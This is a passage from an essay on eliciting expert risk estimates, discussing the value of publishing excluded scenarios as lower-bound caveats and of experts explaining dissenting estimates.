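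There also seems to be no test of whether publishing a list of excluded scenarios, with reasons, leads to better estimates. The argument for publishing one is that it takes little effort and lets other people find mistakes, as with the odd treatment of physics experiments in the Global Challenges Foundation's 2015 report. The list also helps readers interpret the total risk estimate. Jackson and colleagues note that a model covering only some scenarios may effectively give a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound is useful for comparing precautions but not for declaring something safe, and it fails if experts overestimated the risk from the scenarios that remained.

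Reporting dissent has more support, at least when the dissenters explain themselves. Written reasons and discussion helped to expose individual experts' mistakes in the cybersecurity and Great Barrier Reef studies. A list of conflicting percentages is much less useful for finding mistakes. Shendruk prints such a list, with estimates from above zero to above 95%, and treats the spread as what one would expect from made-up numbers. If the people who gave the highest and lowest estimates had each described the steps they were relying on, readers could have looked for the step where they disagreed. Some experts will do this only anonymously, like the disease specialists who refused to let David Manheim quote them.
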